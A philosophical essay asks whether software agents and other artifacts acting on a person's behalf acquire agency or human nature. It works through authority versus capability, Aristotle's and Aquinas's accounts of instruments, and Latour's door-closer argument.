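# Do artifacts that act on our behalf come to share human nature or agency?

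## What it means for an artifact to act for someone

An artifact is a thing people make for a purpose, and many are made to do tasks that a person would otherwise do, such as a spring that closes a door or a program that buys a ticket. Some thinkers hold that an artifact acting on a person's behalf takes on something of that person, perhaps agency, meaning the capacity to act rather than merely cause effects, or even human nature. Others reply that the artifact resembles people only in what it does. The dispute is older than computing, but most of its examples now involve software that books, buys and negotiates.

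Suppose Ana tells a program to book her a flight for under 300 pounds. The program compares offers, accepts an airline's terms and pays. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a similar case when Google introduced a payments protocol for such programs. The user supplies dates, a place and a budget. The program deals with airlines and hotels until it finds a combination that fits, then signs the flight and hotel bookings at the same time.

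What is true of Ana's program because it did this for her? There are at least four answers, and people often run them together:

1. It does what a person would do.
2. It acts in Ana's place and with her authority.
3. It has agency of its own, which belongs to the program and is not just Ana's agency exercised through it.
4. It shares human nature, whatever it is that makes something a human being.

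In this vocabulary, Ana is the principal, the person on whose behalf the work is done. The program is her delegate, the person or thing that carries out the task. The term doesn't imply that a delegate has a mind.

Each claim on the list can be true while the next one down is false. Suppose a thief loads the same program with Ana's stolen card. The program compares, accepts and pays as before, much as a travel clerk would, but Ana has authorised none of it. "Capability and authority are distinct," writes Foster (2026) in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Being able to spend money does not give a program permission to spend it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. It did what shoppers do at a checkout, but that does not establish that anyone had authorised it to pay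 that much for eggs. Google's protocol is partly meant to settle such doubts. According to Axios (2025), in *Google's new plan to build trust in AI agents as personal shoppers*, its designers want it to prove that the user gave the program "specific authority" for the purchase. Such proof is needed because a program can make a purchase without having the authority to do so.

A delegate can have authority without having agency of its own. A standing order at Ana's bank pays her rent on the first of the month. The landlord accepts the money as hers, and she can cancel the order at any time, but few people would say it has the capacity to act. Foster's definition of an agent helps explain why authority and agency are separate questions. It has four parts: a goal, a generator that works out courses of action while the program runs, a memory, and an interface to the world. He deliberately leaves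 out authority because it is a relation between an agent and its principal, not part of the agent's internal state. If Ana's program ran against a dummy airline with nobody's money, its workings could be identical line for line, but it would no longer have authority.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner as examples of agency without human nature. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, which a system can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. The larva swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a spot on a reef to anchor itself. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either of them "some title to being an agent",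 as long as we remember that they have these capacities only to a low degree. A cat is another example for readers who find these cases too generous. Human nature can also exist without the agency needed to book a flight or authorise someone else to book one, as it does in a newborn baby.

### Two senses of "agent"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent". Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, trace it to the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and in that basic sense anything that does anything is an agent. In law and economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another. Benthall and Clark call this an "agent-for" and add that it serves a purpose that matters to somebody else. An estate agent is an agent in both senses, while bleach is a cleaning agent only in the basic sense. The legal sense is narrower still, because it requires a person who has agreed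 to act for the principal and under the principal's control. This is one reason Riedl and Desai warn against equating software agents with human ones.

Computer science inherited the ambiguity of the word "agent". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) suggests that early AI researchers borrowed the word from neighbouring fields such as physics and biology, and finds a mixture of chemical, biological, economic and social senses in their usage. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) collected ten rival definitions, plus a list of frequently asked questions whose compilers declined to define the term. A leading textbook counted as an agent anything that could be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, whether or not it did so for anyone. IBM's definition required an agent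 to carry out operations "on behalf of a user or another program".

Franklin and Graesser argued that acting for someone requires being able to act, so they began by defining what it is to be an agent at all. They defined an autonomous agent as a part of an environment that senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. They acknowledged that a thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not because it runs once, stops, and does not normally affect its own later input.

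But the payroll program does pay people on the employer's behalf. Either it does not really act in the employer's place, which would be surprising, or "acts" has a looser sense in "acts for another" than in Franklin and Graesser's definition. On the looser reading, their inference from agent-for to doer is safe but establishes very little. On the stricter reading it would establish much more, but one would have to show that the delegate acts in the strict sense before calling it an agent-for, and the fact that it works for somebody does not show this. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) builds this order into a classification. A system must first meet a minimum for being an agent at all, which includes perception, intent and feedback, and a mandate cannot make up for failing it. If the system meets the minimum, its agency is classed as delegated or autonomous depending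 on whether anybody holds a mandate over it.

A shift between the senses is easy to miss in ordinary prose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) contrasts a system that names the best train from Paris to London with one that books the ticket, and concludes that the second is no longer a mere tool but an "actor" in society. The next paragraph defends the word "agent" with a dictionary entry, "a person who acts for or represents another", and with the examples of lawyers and literary agents. The system's ability to book the ticket supports calling it an actor, while the existence of a user who wants the ticket supports calling it an agent in the dictionary's sense. A reader could easily conclude that the system is an actor *because* it represents someone, which is more than Krook argues; he describes such systems as lacking personhood.

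### Action and human nature

Whether Ana's program has agency of its own depends on what it takes to act. Most philosophers start from a view that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry divides into a standard conception and a standard theory. The standard conception explains action in terms of intentional action, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. An event is something a person did if it was intentional under at least one description. For example, someone who turns on a light on purpose, and thereby alerts a burglar, has alerted the burglar, though not intentionally. The standard theory adds that desires, beliefs or intentions must both make the behaviour reasonable from the agent's own point of view and cause it in the right way.

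When Ana books for herself, her wish to travel and her belief that this fare will get her there cause her to press the key and are her reasons for pressing it. If a falling book hits the same key, the airline receives the same order, but nobody has acted. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of the man on his rope unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His wish causes the man to fall, but loosening his grip is not an action.

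*Active Inference* (2026) applies Davidson's view to AI, requiring that behaviour be intentional, rational, and explicable by the mental states that caused it. This raises the question of whether a program has mental states that could cause its behaviour. Instrumentalists, following Daniel Dennett, attribute a goal or belief wherever doing so helps predict what a system will do. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses a similar test for minimal goals. Saying that a chess program is after the opponent's queen sometimes helps predict its moves, but saying that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right predicts nothing extra. Ana's program would pass, since describing it as "looking for something under 300 pounds" lets an observer predict what will happen when a fare rises to 310. Realists also require the right internal states, with the right content, and according to the Stanford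 Encyclopedia entry it is far from obvious that artificial systems have them. Dung distinguishes acting for reasons from having minimal goals. He proposes that having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, would be enough for acting for reasons, and he leaves open whether something less would do.

Other accounts of agency do not require mental representations, but they do not always count machines as agents. One that the encyclopedia describes, from Barandiaran and colleagues, credits bacteria with minimal agency because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings and maintain themselves through metabolism. Computers have no metabolism, so Ana's program does not qualify. Chai and Railton, however, count the vacuum cleaner as an agent. Opinion is also divided on large language models, the text-generating systems inside most current software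 agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that they have the forms of agency people attribute to them, while *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that they arguably already respond to reasons, if only weakly. A claim that an artifact has agency of its own is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which account of agency it relies on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* entry distinguishes five uses of the phrase "human nature", most of them from Aristotle or his readers. The phrase can mean whatever in human beings does not result from intention, culture or training. It can mean an inner blueprint, like the plan of an oak in an acorn, or the mature form that the blueprint leads to. Since Aristotle thought people ought to realise that form, it can also mean a standard for judging them. Finally, it can mean the property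 that makes an organism a member of *Homo sapiens*, a use that is hard to reconcile with evolutionary biology. The old slogan that the human being is a rational animal has been used to say what human nature is in several of these senses.

Whether Ana's booking program could share human nature depends on what human nature is. If it is membership of a biological species, the program can't share it. If it is a characteristic capacity such as reasoning, the program might, because something that is not an organism could conceivably reason. The Cambridge University Press book *Human Nature* instead places our nature in how traits appear within and across human life histories, so having one human trait, or ten, would not amount to having it. *Recent Work Human Nature* (2014) reports a complaint that Western discussions overlook ways of classifying things in which humankind and personhood are not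 confined to human beings. If people draw the boundary by their relations with a thing, its place in a household or community could matter more than its anatomy.

### The bare inference and its gap

An artifact can perform a human task for a human without having agency of its own or sharing human nature. A dishwasher does a task for people that they used to do by hand, yet it has neither. So the simplest argument for likeness, that an artifact is human-like because it performs a human task for a human, is invalid if "human-like" means having either one. A defender could reply that the dishwasher is human-like in the sense that it gets plates clean as people do. That is true, but it only repeats the premise that the dishwasher performs a human task.

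A signature stamp, unlike a dishwasher, can represent someone. When a manager's assistant uses the stamp under her instructions, the mark can commit her to a contract, just as her handwritten signature could. The stamp stands in for her, by her authority and with consequences for third parties, but it is still a piece of rubber on a handle and has no agency of its own.

Most people feel less sure when the example is Ana's program, and they may be right to. The program handles language and picks one fare over another, which no dishwasher does. Those are facts about how the program works, though, and they would hold equally in the run against the dummy airline. To get from "it acts for Ana" to "it is like Ana" one needs a further premise linking the two, and it has to be a premise that does not also let in the stamp, unless its defender is content with a sort of likeness that stamps have. People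 have offered at least these:

- An instrument works through the power of whoever uses it and so shares in the user's action, a thought that draws on Thomas Aquinas's account of instrumental causes.
- A machine that people put in a human's place is already human-like, as the sociologist Bruno Latour argued about an automatic door-closer.
- Computers serve their users as lawyers and brokers serve clients, which makes them "surrogate agents" in the phrase of Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers.
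- Whatever speaks or acts by another's authority takes on something of that person's standing, a reading of Thomas Hobbes's distinction between the author who owns words and deeds and the actor who performs them.
- An artifact has purposes because its makers gave it some, and having purposes is a mark of mind, even if *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) would class what it has as derived intentionality, an aboutness that outsiders attribute to it.
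- Whatever does the same thing as a human agent is an agent too, regardless of what it consists of.
- A thing that people make in their own image inherits some of their nature.
- Doing human work is part of what makes someone human, so whatever shares the work shares the nature.
- A system able to respond to someone else's reasons should be able to respond to its own, a step that *Against Coercion* puts as a question: "why not to its own?"

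## Whether an instrument shares in the nature of its user

Ana uses a program to buy her flight, much as a carpenter uses an axe to cut wood. On one view, an instrument works through its user's power and so takes on something of the user. Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, and Thomas Aquinas, who built on his work in the thirteenth century AD, both examined what instruments are. Aristotle's account is an unusually good test of this view because he counted some people as instruments.

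### Aristotle's living and lifeless tools

In *Politics*, Aristotle says that a household needs instruments just as a craft does. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument, the rudder, and a living one, the look-out man, because Aristotle counts an assistant in a craft as a kind of instrument. He likewise calls a slave a living possession that ranks ahead of other instruments. Devecka (2013), in *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots*, translates this last phrase as "an instrument in place of several instruments" and takes Aristotle to mean that a servant combines in himself all the tools he handles and directs.

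Aristotle also distinguishes instruments of production from instruments of action. A weaver's shuttle produces something beyond its own use, namely cloth, while a bed or a coat provides only its use. He says that living is action rather than production, so a slave, who helps the master to live, is an instrument of action. This brings him close to the idea that an instrument shares in its user. He calls the slave "a living but separated part" of the master's body, and says that a slave shares the master's life more closely than a craftsman does. But the life they share is life in one household, and Aristotle never suggests that sharing it makes the slave human.

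He then imagines doing without living instruments because every tool could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre with no hand to guide them, master craftsmen would need no servants, and masters no slaves. His models come from myth: the moving statues of Daedalus, and the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which entered the gods' assembly by themselves. According to Devecka, the passage can be read as a fantasy that ties the end of slavery to something impossible, or as a description of machines that people might build. Devecka favours a qualified version of the second reading. Homer gives the tripods wheels, and Aristotle elsewhere preserves a comic writer's explanation that quicksilver moved Daedalus's statues. The scholar Sylvia Berryman, whom Devecka answers, thinks the early stories describe only divine magic, not mechanical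 devices.

On both readings the shuttle takes over the slave's work. Devecka thinks the passage also shows that Aristotle took a slave to be the sort of thing a robot could replace. An owner may have seen slaves that way, but the shuttle only has to weave the cloth to replace the slave.

In a passage on embryos that Devecka quotes, Aristotle compares the growing animal to automatic puppets, in which one part moves the next after an initial push from outside. Galluzzo (2024), in *Automatic Puppets, Toy Carts, and Robots*, concludes that such automata do not undermine Aristotle's sharp distinction between artifacts and living things, because even a complex artifact has only the purpose that its maker's interests give it, while an organism has ends of its own. *Aristotle's Ontology of Artefacts* (2023) attributes an even stricter view to Aristotle, on which artifacts are not substances at all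 because they have less unity than natural wholes. On either interpretation, a shuttle that wove by itself would still be an artifact.

### What slavery shows about service

Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. He wrote that such a person shares in reason "enough to apprehend, but not to have" it, while the lower animals cannot even apprehend it. Later in the same book he says that slaves "are men and share in rational principle", but cannot deliberate at all. In *The Nicomachean Ethics* he calls the slave a living tool and the tool a lifeless slave. He argues that a master has nothing in common with a tool, and so can't be friends with a slave as a slave. But the master can be friends with him as a human being, because there seems to be some justice between any human being and anyone who can share in a system of law or be party to an agreement.

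Aristotle's defence of slavery fails, partly on his own evidence. Considering the terms of an agreement is deliberation, so anyone who can enter an agreement can deliberate. Aristotle also criticises people who would only give slaves orders and never converse with them, but there would be little point in admonishing someone who could not think about what he heard. He admits that nature often gives people the body of a free person without the soul, or the soul without the body, and that war enslaves people who are not slaves by nature. The people enslaved in his time were therefore not the group his theory required.

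Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial*, points to another inconsistency. Aristotle denies in his ethical works that master and slave have any common benefit, but says in the *Politics* that they have the same interest. Lockwood quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called Aristotle's defence of natural slavery "a disaster". The defence would fail even if it were consistent, because no one is born fit only to obey, and deliberating badly does not make a person someone else's property.

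Aristotle's concession in the *Ethics* is worth keeping. An enslaved weaver was human before her capture, remained human at the loom, and would still be human if freed. Her owner's use of her as an instrument took away her freedom but not her human nature. Aristotle's self-moving shuttle could make the same cloth for the same owner without being human, so service neither confers human nature nor removes it. His view that a thing's function determines its kind might better support the claim that the shuttle shares human nature, but that argument would depend on the type of work the shuttle does, not on whom it serves.

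Slave owners who called people tools were wrong because the people they owned could reason, make promises and suffer, and could have done so even if they had never worked for anyone. Those who call programs tools may also be wrong, but to show that Ana's program is more than a tool, one would need facts of that sort about the program.

### Aquinas's axe

Aquinas needed an account of instruments for a theological reason. In *Whether the sacraments are the cause of grace*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he asks whether the water of baptism really does anything to the soul. Some theologians compared a sacrament to a leaden coin for which, by the king's command, the bearer receives a hundred pounds. The coin does not cause the payment by anything it does. It is only a sign of what the king wants, rather as a signature stamp is a sign of what a manager has agreed to. Aquinas thought that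 the water did more than this, and he used a craftsman's axe to explain how:

1. A principal cause works by the power of its own form, meaning whatever makes it the kind of thing it is, and its effect resembles that form. Fire is hot and makes other things hot.
2. An instrumental cause works only through the motion that a principal cause gives it.
3. The effect therefore resembles the principal cause and not the instrument. A couch is not like the axe that shaped it. It is like the art in the craftsman's mind.
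4. The instrument has two actions. The axe cuts because it is sharp, and it makes a couch because a craftsman is using it in the exercise of his art.
5. The axe performs the instrumental action only by performing its own. It makes the couch by cutting.

The philosopher Gloria Frost explains the same view in *What is Instrumental Causation* with the example of a builder using a saw to build a house. She stresses that the saw contributes the cutting and doesn't just passively transmit the builder's power. The builder picks a saw rather than a hammer because the job needs cutting. But the saw has no power of its own to build houses. It receives that power from the builder while he is moving it and loses it when he stops.

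So an instrument does share in its user in one sense. In *On the Power of God*, Aquinas writes that the craftsman moves the axe "so that it participates in his power". Anyone who thinks that tools take on something of the people who use them can fairly cite this line. But the sharing is very limited. *Whether there be in the sacraments a power of causing grace*, another of his articles on the sacraments, describes an instrument's power as incomplete, passing from one thing into another as motion does. *On the Power of God* compares this power to colours in the air. It says that a craftsman can give an axe sharpness as a permanent form, but cannot give it the power of his art in that way "unless it were endowed with intelligence". The axe stays sharp after he puts it down, but it can make a couch only while he is using it.

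An axe used to make furniture keeps its own nature. It borrows its user's skill without becoming the kind of thing that has that skill. Aquinas was committed to this view because he held that every created thing acts as an instrument of God. If instruments acquired their user's nature, created things such as fire would be divine. He allows that creatures are like God to some extent, in that they exist and act, but denies that this likeness could make them God's equals.

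Some instruments, such as a hand or a king's emissary, are human, but they do not get their human nature from being used. *In Duobus Modis* (Meinert, 2013) sets out how Aquinas would classify instruments. They are animate or inanimate, and they are either joined to the user as part of one being or separate from the user. A hand is inanimate and joined, a king's emissary is animate and separate, and a pen or a computer is inanimate and separate. The only instrument that is both animate and joined is the humanity of Christ. The hand is human because it is part of a human being, and it would be human even if its owner never used it. The emissary was human before the king sent him anywhere.

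### The booking program as an instrument

On Aquinas's account, the program's own action is to read listings, compare prices and send messages. Booking Ana's trip is its instrumental action, which it performs by doing those things at her request. The booking resembles the plan in Ana's mind, with her dates, destination and limit of 300 pounds. Once the job is over, the program can still compare fares, but it has no further part in her trip.

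Several recent writers in Aquinas's tradition understand AI as an instrument. Davison (2024), in *Tools are for the worker*, treats machine learning as an instrumental cause and gives the primary position to its human makers and users. He holds that an instrument, by definition, acts only because an agent moves it. In an interview, Christ Church, Oxford's *AI meets theology*, he said more bluntly that instruments "don't act; we act with them", but added that in a sense the chisel does produce the statue. Hernandez Sanchez (2026) argues that AI is at best an instrumental cause under human direction, and at worst an obstacle to our own agency. Pope Leo XIV has called AI "above all else a tool". Reilly (2026), in *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More*, accepts this description but considers it incomplete.

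### An instrument that nobody is moving

An axe stops cutting when the carpenter goes to bed, but a program can keep working while its user sleeps. Suppose Ana sends her request at nine in the evening and falls asleep. At three in the morning a fare drops. The program notices, rejects an even cheaper flight with a nine-hour layover, chooses one through Zurich and pays. Nobody is moving it, and Ana never mentioned layovers. Frost's saw loses its power to build as soon as the builder stops moving it. If the same rule applies strictly to the program, it lost its share in Ana's power shortly after nine, hours before it bought the ticket.

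A Thomist, or follower of Aquinas, would say that this takes "moving" too literally. Frost points out that a king moves his servant by giving a command, and a rider moves a horse by showing it a carrot. The mover also doesn't have to stay in contact with what it moves. In *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, Aquinas describes an arrow that flies straight to its target as if it could reason about where to go, but the reason is the archer's. He says the same of clocks and all the engines people build. On this view, Ana and the program's engineers correspond to the archer, and what happens overnight corresponds to the arrow's flight.

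Aquinas also discusses an animal that, unlike an arrow, seems to choose its route. A hound following a stag comes to a crossroads. It sniffs at one road and then another, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out that the stag had gone that way. Aquinas denies that the hound has made a choice. He thinks that choosing requires an appetite that can go towards several things, and that nature fixes an animal's appetite on one, just as it fixes fire on rising. He attributes the order in the hound's behaviour to God, who made the hound, just as he attributes the order in a clock's movements to the clockmaker. A Thomist can likewise say that the sensible choice of Zurich is evidence of the engineers' intelligence, not the program's.

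This is a good reply to anyone who infers from clever behaviour alone that the program chooses. It is much weaker as an argument that the program does not choose. Aquinas's evidence about animals is that all those with the same nature always act in the same way. But two runs of the same language model, given the same request, can book different flights. A Thomist may fairly answer that variation is not choice, since dice vary too. Even so, the Thomist can't cite uniform behaviour as evidence here, and needs some other reason for denying that the program chooses.

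The rule that an effect resembles its principal cause is also harder to apply here than it was to the couch. Ana had her dates and her limit in mind, but not Zurich, and the engineers had never heard of her trip. One can say that the booking resembles the general method the engineers supplied, which led to Zurich, but teachers supply general methods too, and we don't usually conclude that a teacher is acting whenever a former pupil uses them.

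A more serious difficulty is that "instrument" has two senses, which Aquinas distinguishes in a passage Meinert quotes. In the proper sense, an instrument is something like a saw, which receives no principle of its own motion from whoever moves it. More commonly, the word means anything that moves something else and is itself moved, even if it also moves itself. Aquinas gives the human mind as an example and says that an instrument of this sort can be free. To call Ana's program an instrument in the proper sense, one must show that it has no inner principle of motion, and its behaviour at three in the morning puts that in doubt. Meinert pairs the computer with the pen, which suits a word processor better than a program that shops overnight. If Ana's program is an instrument only in the wider sense, it could still have agency of its own.

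Another of Aquinas's tests has a similar problem. *Of God and His Creatures*, an English version of his *Summa contra Gentiles*, classes whatever is worked by another thing as an instrument and whatever works by itself as a prime agent. A Thomist can reply that working by itself means controlling one's own acts, which the program cannot do because it cannot give up Ana's goal and adopt another. Yet Aquinas holds that nature also fixes the human will on one goal, the good in general, and leaves open which particular goods to pursue. Similarly, the program is fixed on finding Ana a flight for under 300 pounds, but which flight seems to be left open. A Thomist would say that the likeness is superficial, because a person understands what makes an option good, while the program only calculates. That may be right, but calling the program an instrument does not support this claim about what it understands.

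The exception Aquinas made for an intelligent axe supports the same conclusion. Ana's program keeps its skill at arranging trips between one customer and the next. This skill may be just an elaborate kind of sharpness, a procedure the program can run without knowing what a journey is. Or it may be closer to the craftsman's art, in which case the program has at least some of the intelligence that Aquinas thought a tool would need to keep such a power. That intelligence would be a reason to credit the program with agency of its own, whoever was using it, but not to call it human. Aquinas believed that angels were intelligent but not human.

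## Latour's claim that a machine in a human's place is already human-like

A carpenter has to hold his axe for it to make anything, but an automatic door-closer can do a porter's job of shutting the door without an operator. Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, argues that such a device is already human-like, or "anthropomorphic through and through".

The title borrows from cosmology. Some physicists think the universe contains too little matter to balance their calculations. Latour thinks sociologists have a similar shortfall, because the ties and moral rules they study look too weak to hold a society together. He suggests they have left out objects like seat belts, locks and doors, which also keep people in order.

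Latour's main example is a handwritten notice he saw one freezing February day at La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris, which read "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". A groom can be a servant who minds a door, but the word is also a French trademark for an automatic door-closer, and the one in this building had broken. Latour thinks the notice was accurate, though most readers would take it as a joke.

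### Measuring a device by the work it saves

Latour starts with the hinge. A building needs a way in, but a hole in the wall lets in the cold. Without a door, he says, people would have to knock through the wall each time they came in and then rebuild it behind them. With a hinged door, they just push. He measures what the hinges do by the difference between these two amounts of work. He applies the same rule to any device by imagining what people, or other things, would have to do if it were not there. Latour calls this shift of effort "delegation", so he counts even a hinge as a delegate.

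Even with hinges, people forget to close the door. The job could be given to a porter, which would leave one person to discipline instead of hundreds. But a porter costs money, the work is dull and badly paid, and after two reliable months he may fail on the sixty-second day. The job can then pass from the porter to a spring, which needs little attention once fitted and works "in any weather and at any time of the day".

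The two columns are good for finding out what a device is for, but the answer depends on what one imagines in its place. People without hinges would hang up a curtain rather than demolish a wall twice a visit, and compared with a curtain the hinge saves very little work. Latour acknowledges in a note the dangers of such comparisons, which the sociologist Harry Collins had pointed out, and says he uses them only to outline his approach.

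The rule also applies to things nobody made. Suppose a hill shelters a village from the north wind. Without it, the villagers would have to build a wall or plant a row of trees. The hill saves them that work, but it isn't acting for them. Likewise, if we imagine Ana without her program, we learn that she would have spent the evening comparing fares. That is a fair measure of how useful the program is, but not of whether it has agency of its own.

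Latour's delegation doesn't require anyone's authority either. The door-closer does a porter's work, but unlike Ana's program it commits nobody to anything.

### Prescription

A strong spring slams the door. People who work in the building learn to go through quickly and keep their distance from whoever is in front, while visitors get bloody noses. Latour calls the behaviour that a device imposes back on people "prescription", a term he takes from his colleague Madeleine Akrich.

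A hydraulic piston stops the door from slamming. It stores some of the energy each person uses to push the door open, then releases it slowly to close the door behind them. But now everyone has to push hard enough to supply that energy. Latour's young nephews and his grandmother could not get in by themselves, and people carrying furniture or packages had trouble too.

Latour calls prescription "the moral and ethical dimension of mechanisms". His car, for example, sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt. One morning, in a bad mood, he tried to drive without the belt, but gave in after twenty seconds of noise. In Berlin he found a key with a bit at each end. It made even careless tenants lock the street door, because after unlocking the door they could get the key back only by pushing it through to the other side and locking the door again from there.

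Latour's own description of the key suggests that the lock isn't conscientious. He says the locksmiths replaced a scheme that relied on morality with one that relied on "dire necessity". Tenants no longer need to be conscientious, but that doesn't mean the lock has become conscientious for them. It would hold the key just as firmly if the landlord were using it to keep people prisoner.

### Three senses of "anthropomorphic"

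Latour points out that the Greek roots of "anthropomorphic" can mean either having human shape or giving shape to humans. He then lists three senses in which the word fits the door-closer:

1. Humans made it.
2. It substitutes for what people do and permanently occupies a human's position.
3. It shapes human action, by prescribing what sort of people can pass through the door.

All three statements are true of the door-closer, but none of them means that it has a human shape or any other human trait.

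Being made by humans is a fact about a machine's origin. It is also true of a spoon, so it cannot distinguish artifacts that act on our behalf from other artifacts.

It takes very little to occupy a human's position, so doing so is weak support for Latour's claim, although it sounds more promising. Latour mentions that a salesman can hold a door open with his foot, and that a carpet can then take over from the foot. The carpet doesn't become any more like a foot by taking its position. A human can also take a machine's position. If the historians had hired a porter until someone mended the spring, he would have done so, but nobody would conclude that he had become a machine.

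A thing can shape human action without resembling humans, as frost does when it makes people put on coats. Where shaping does produce a likeness, the person may be the one who changes. Kroes and Verbeek, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), retell an ancient Chinese story about a gardener who climbs into a well and carries the water up in his arms. A passer-by recommends a lever. The gardener knows about levers, but his teacher has warned him that anyone who works with machines develops "a machine heart". He worries that people will come to resemble machines, not the reverse.

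A speed bump meets all three descriptions. Humans made it, it does the work of a traffic policeman, and it makes drivers slow down. The French call it a *gendarme couché*, a policeman lying down. A device that meets all three descriptions may have something that a spoon or a frost lacks, but anyone who thinks the descriptions are enough for agency has to say that a speed bump has agency too.

### The figure on the roasting spit

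Latour was born in the Hôtel-Dieu, a hospital in the French town of Beaune. Its kitchen has a sixteenth-century machine for roasting meat. The cook winds up a heavy stone with a large handle, and the stone's weight turns both the spit and a decorative little man called "le Petit Bertrand". Bertrand smiles, moves his head from side to side and appears to turn the spit with a much smaller handle. As a child, Latour liked to believe that Bertrand was doing the work, even though he had often seen his father wind the machine.

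The door-closer does a porter's job without looking like a porter, whereas Bertrand looks like a kitchen servant but does nothing. So a thing doesn't need to look human to do human work, and looking human isn't evidence that it does. Latour instead concludes that without Bertrand the roaster would still not be a "mere mechanism" in which nobody acts, because its builders would only have chosen another style.

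Artifacts sometimes affect people partly because they look human. Latour once slowed down on a motorway for a man in a yellow suit waving a red flag, and realised only as he passed that it was a machine. He also cites a newspaper report that cardboard policemen beside Danish roads had cut speeding by a third. Unlike Bertrand, the cardboard policemen worked, but only because drivers mistook them for officers or remembered that real ones existed. A thing can therefore look human, stand in a human's place and have the effect a human would have without being more than a sheet of cardboard.

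Ana's program may have a human first name and a cheerful manner. If these are like Bertrand's smile, the program would find the same fare without them. But language isn't only decoration here, because the program has to interpret her request. Latour's own test would be to remove the features one at a time and see whether the booking changed, which is a good way to find out which parts a machine needs for its task.

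### Was the door-closer really on strike?

The sociologists Latour is arguing with would accept that people had given the door-closer a job, but they would say that whoever wrote the notice was projecting a human attitude onto a broken spring. Latour asks who gave them the right to decide where real delegation ends and mere projection begins. In his view, people who call machines "mere automatisms" are projecting too, since that is also a chosen way of describing machines. He adds that the word "strike" passed from the vocabulary of things to that of labour relations. He sees only actors that "exchange their properties", rather than separate groups of humans and machines.

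The properties he means are mostly skills and tasks. Latour was tired of shouting at his small son not to sit in the middle of the back seat, and of holding him back with one arm when he braked, so he paid 200 francs for a padded steel bar. The boy could hold on to the bar, which did the job Latour's voice and arm had done. Skills can also pass from things to people. For example, drivers have absorbed so much from car manuals that they hardly glance at one before starting an unfamiliar car.

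This is a helpful way to describe how work moves between people and machines, as long as one keeps track of what has moved. The steel bar took over the job of holding Latour's son, but not Latour's fear that the boy would be hurt, which was why he bought it.

The same care helps distinguish a strike from a breakdown. In another note, Latour mentions that students at a French business school went on strike for five days to get a door-closer for their freezing cafeteria. The school could end the strike by meeting their demand or persuading them to drop it. At La Halle aux Cuirs, Latour explains, the door-closer's hydraulic piston still worked but its spring did not, and nobody could have negotiated with a spring. The notice that called this a strike was therefore a projection.

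Latour is right that nobody should settle such questions in advance. A sociologist who assumed that no machine could ever refuse to work could not recognise a refusal if one occurred. But leaving these questions open does not show that machines are human-like.

Latour's argument has a further problem if it is meant to show that artifacts share human nature. He asks of door-closers, "Are they not our brethren?", but in the same passage he denies that sociologists can fix the final shape of human beings. If humans have no settled shape, there is none for a door-closer to share. He could reply that people and their devices form one another, so neither has a nature apart from the other. That would be a reason to doubt that human nature is fixed, but it wouldn't show that a door-closer has it.

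### What Latour means by an actor

Much of the disagreement disappears once Latour defines his terms. For him, an "actant" is anything that acts, and an "actor" is whatever an account treats as the source of an action. He takes this usage from the study of stories, where a magic ring can move the plot along just as a prince can. He says it has "no relation whatsoever to the sociological definition of an actor", which contrasts action with mere behaviour. In practice, a thing qualifies if it makes a difference to what happens, and he uses the two columns to measure that difference.

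By this definition the door-closer is an actor, because a door swings shut differently with a piston than without one, whatever one thinks about intentions. The hinge is an actor too. But Latour does not try to show that either of them acts for a reason, as the standard account of agency requires.

Some of Latour's sympathisers limit the claim. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reviewed an article by Sayes on what it means for things to have agency in Latour's approach, actor-network theory. According to Sayes, the theory does not claim that things have morals or a will, just that logic, social norms and the law are not the only influences on moral choice and politics. Sayes calls this largely uncontroversial, and it is, but the reviewer complains that he never defines "moral" or "political". The complaint is reasonable, because readers who hear that a door-closer is a moral actor will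 naturally suppose it has some idea of right and wrong.

### The charge of technical determinism

Collins and Yearley (1992), in *Epistemological chicken*, criticised Latour's work on door-closers and his colleague Michel Callon's study of scallops. Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, summarise the criticism as an accusation that they had brought back naturalism and technical determinism. Naturalism here means explaining events by what nature is like, rather than asking how people came to agree on a description of nature. Technical determinism is the view that technology dictates how people live. Many sociologists of science had worked hard to get away from both.

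The charge of determinism does not fit the essay on doors very well. Latour rejects as absurd the idea that one can deduce people's behaviour from their machines, or the machines from the people. Many users in his examples don't cooperate, wedging doors open or crossing on red lights. In one version of his seat belt story, the car will not start until he has buckled up, so he tells his mechanics to disconnect the ignition from the belt sensor.

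The charge of naturalism has more force. Latour explains that the door stayed open because a spring failed. An engineer could give the same explanation without calling the spring an actor. The word may remind sociologists to pay attention to springs, but it adds nothing to the explanation.

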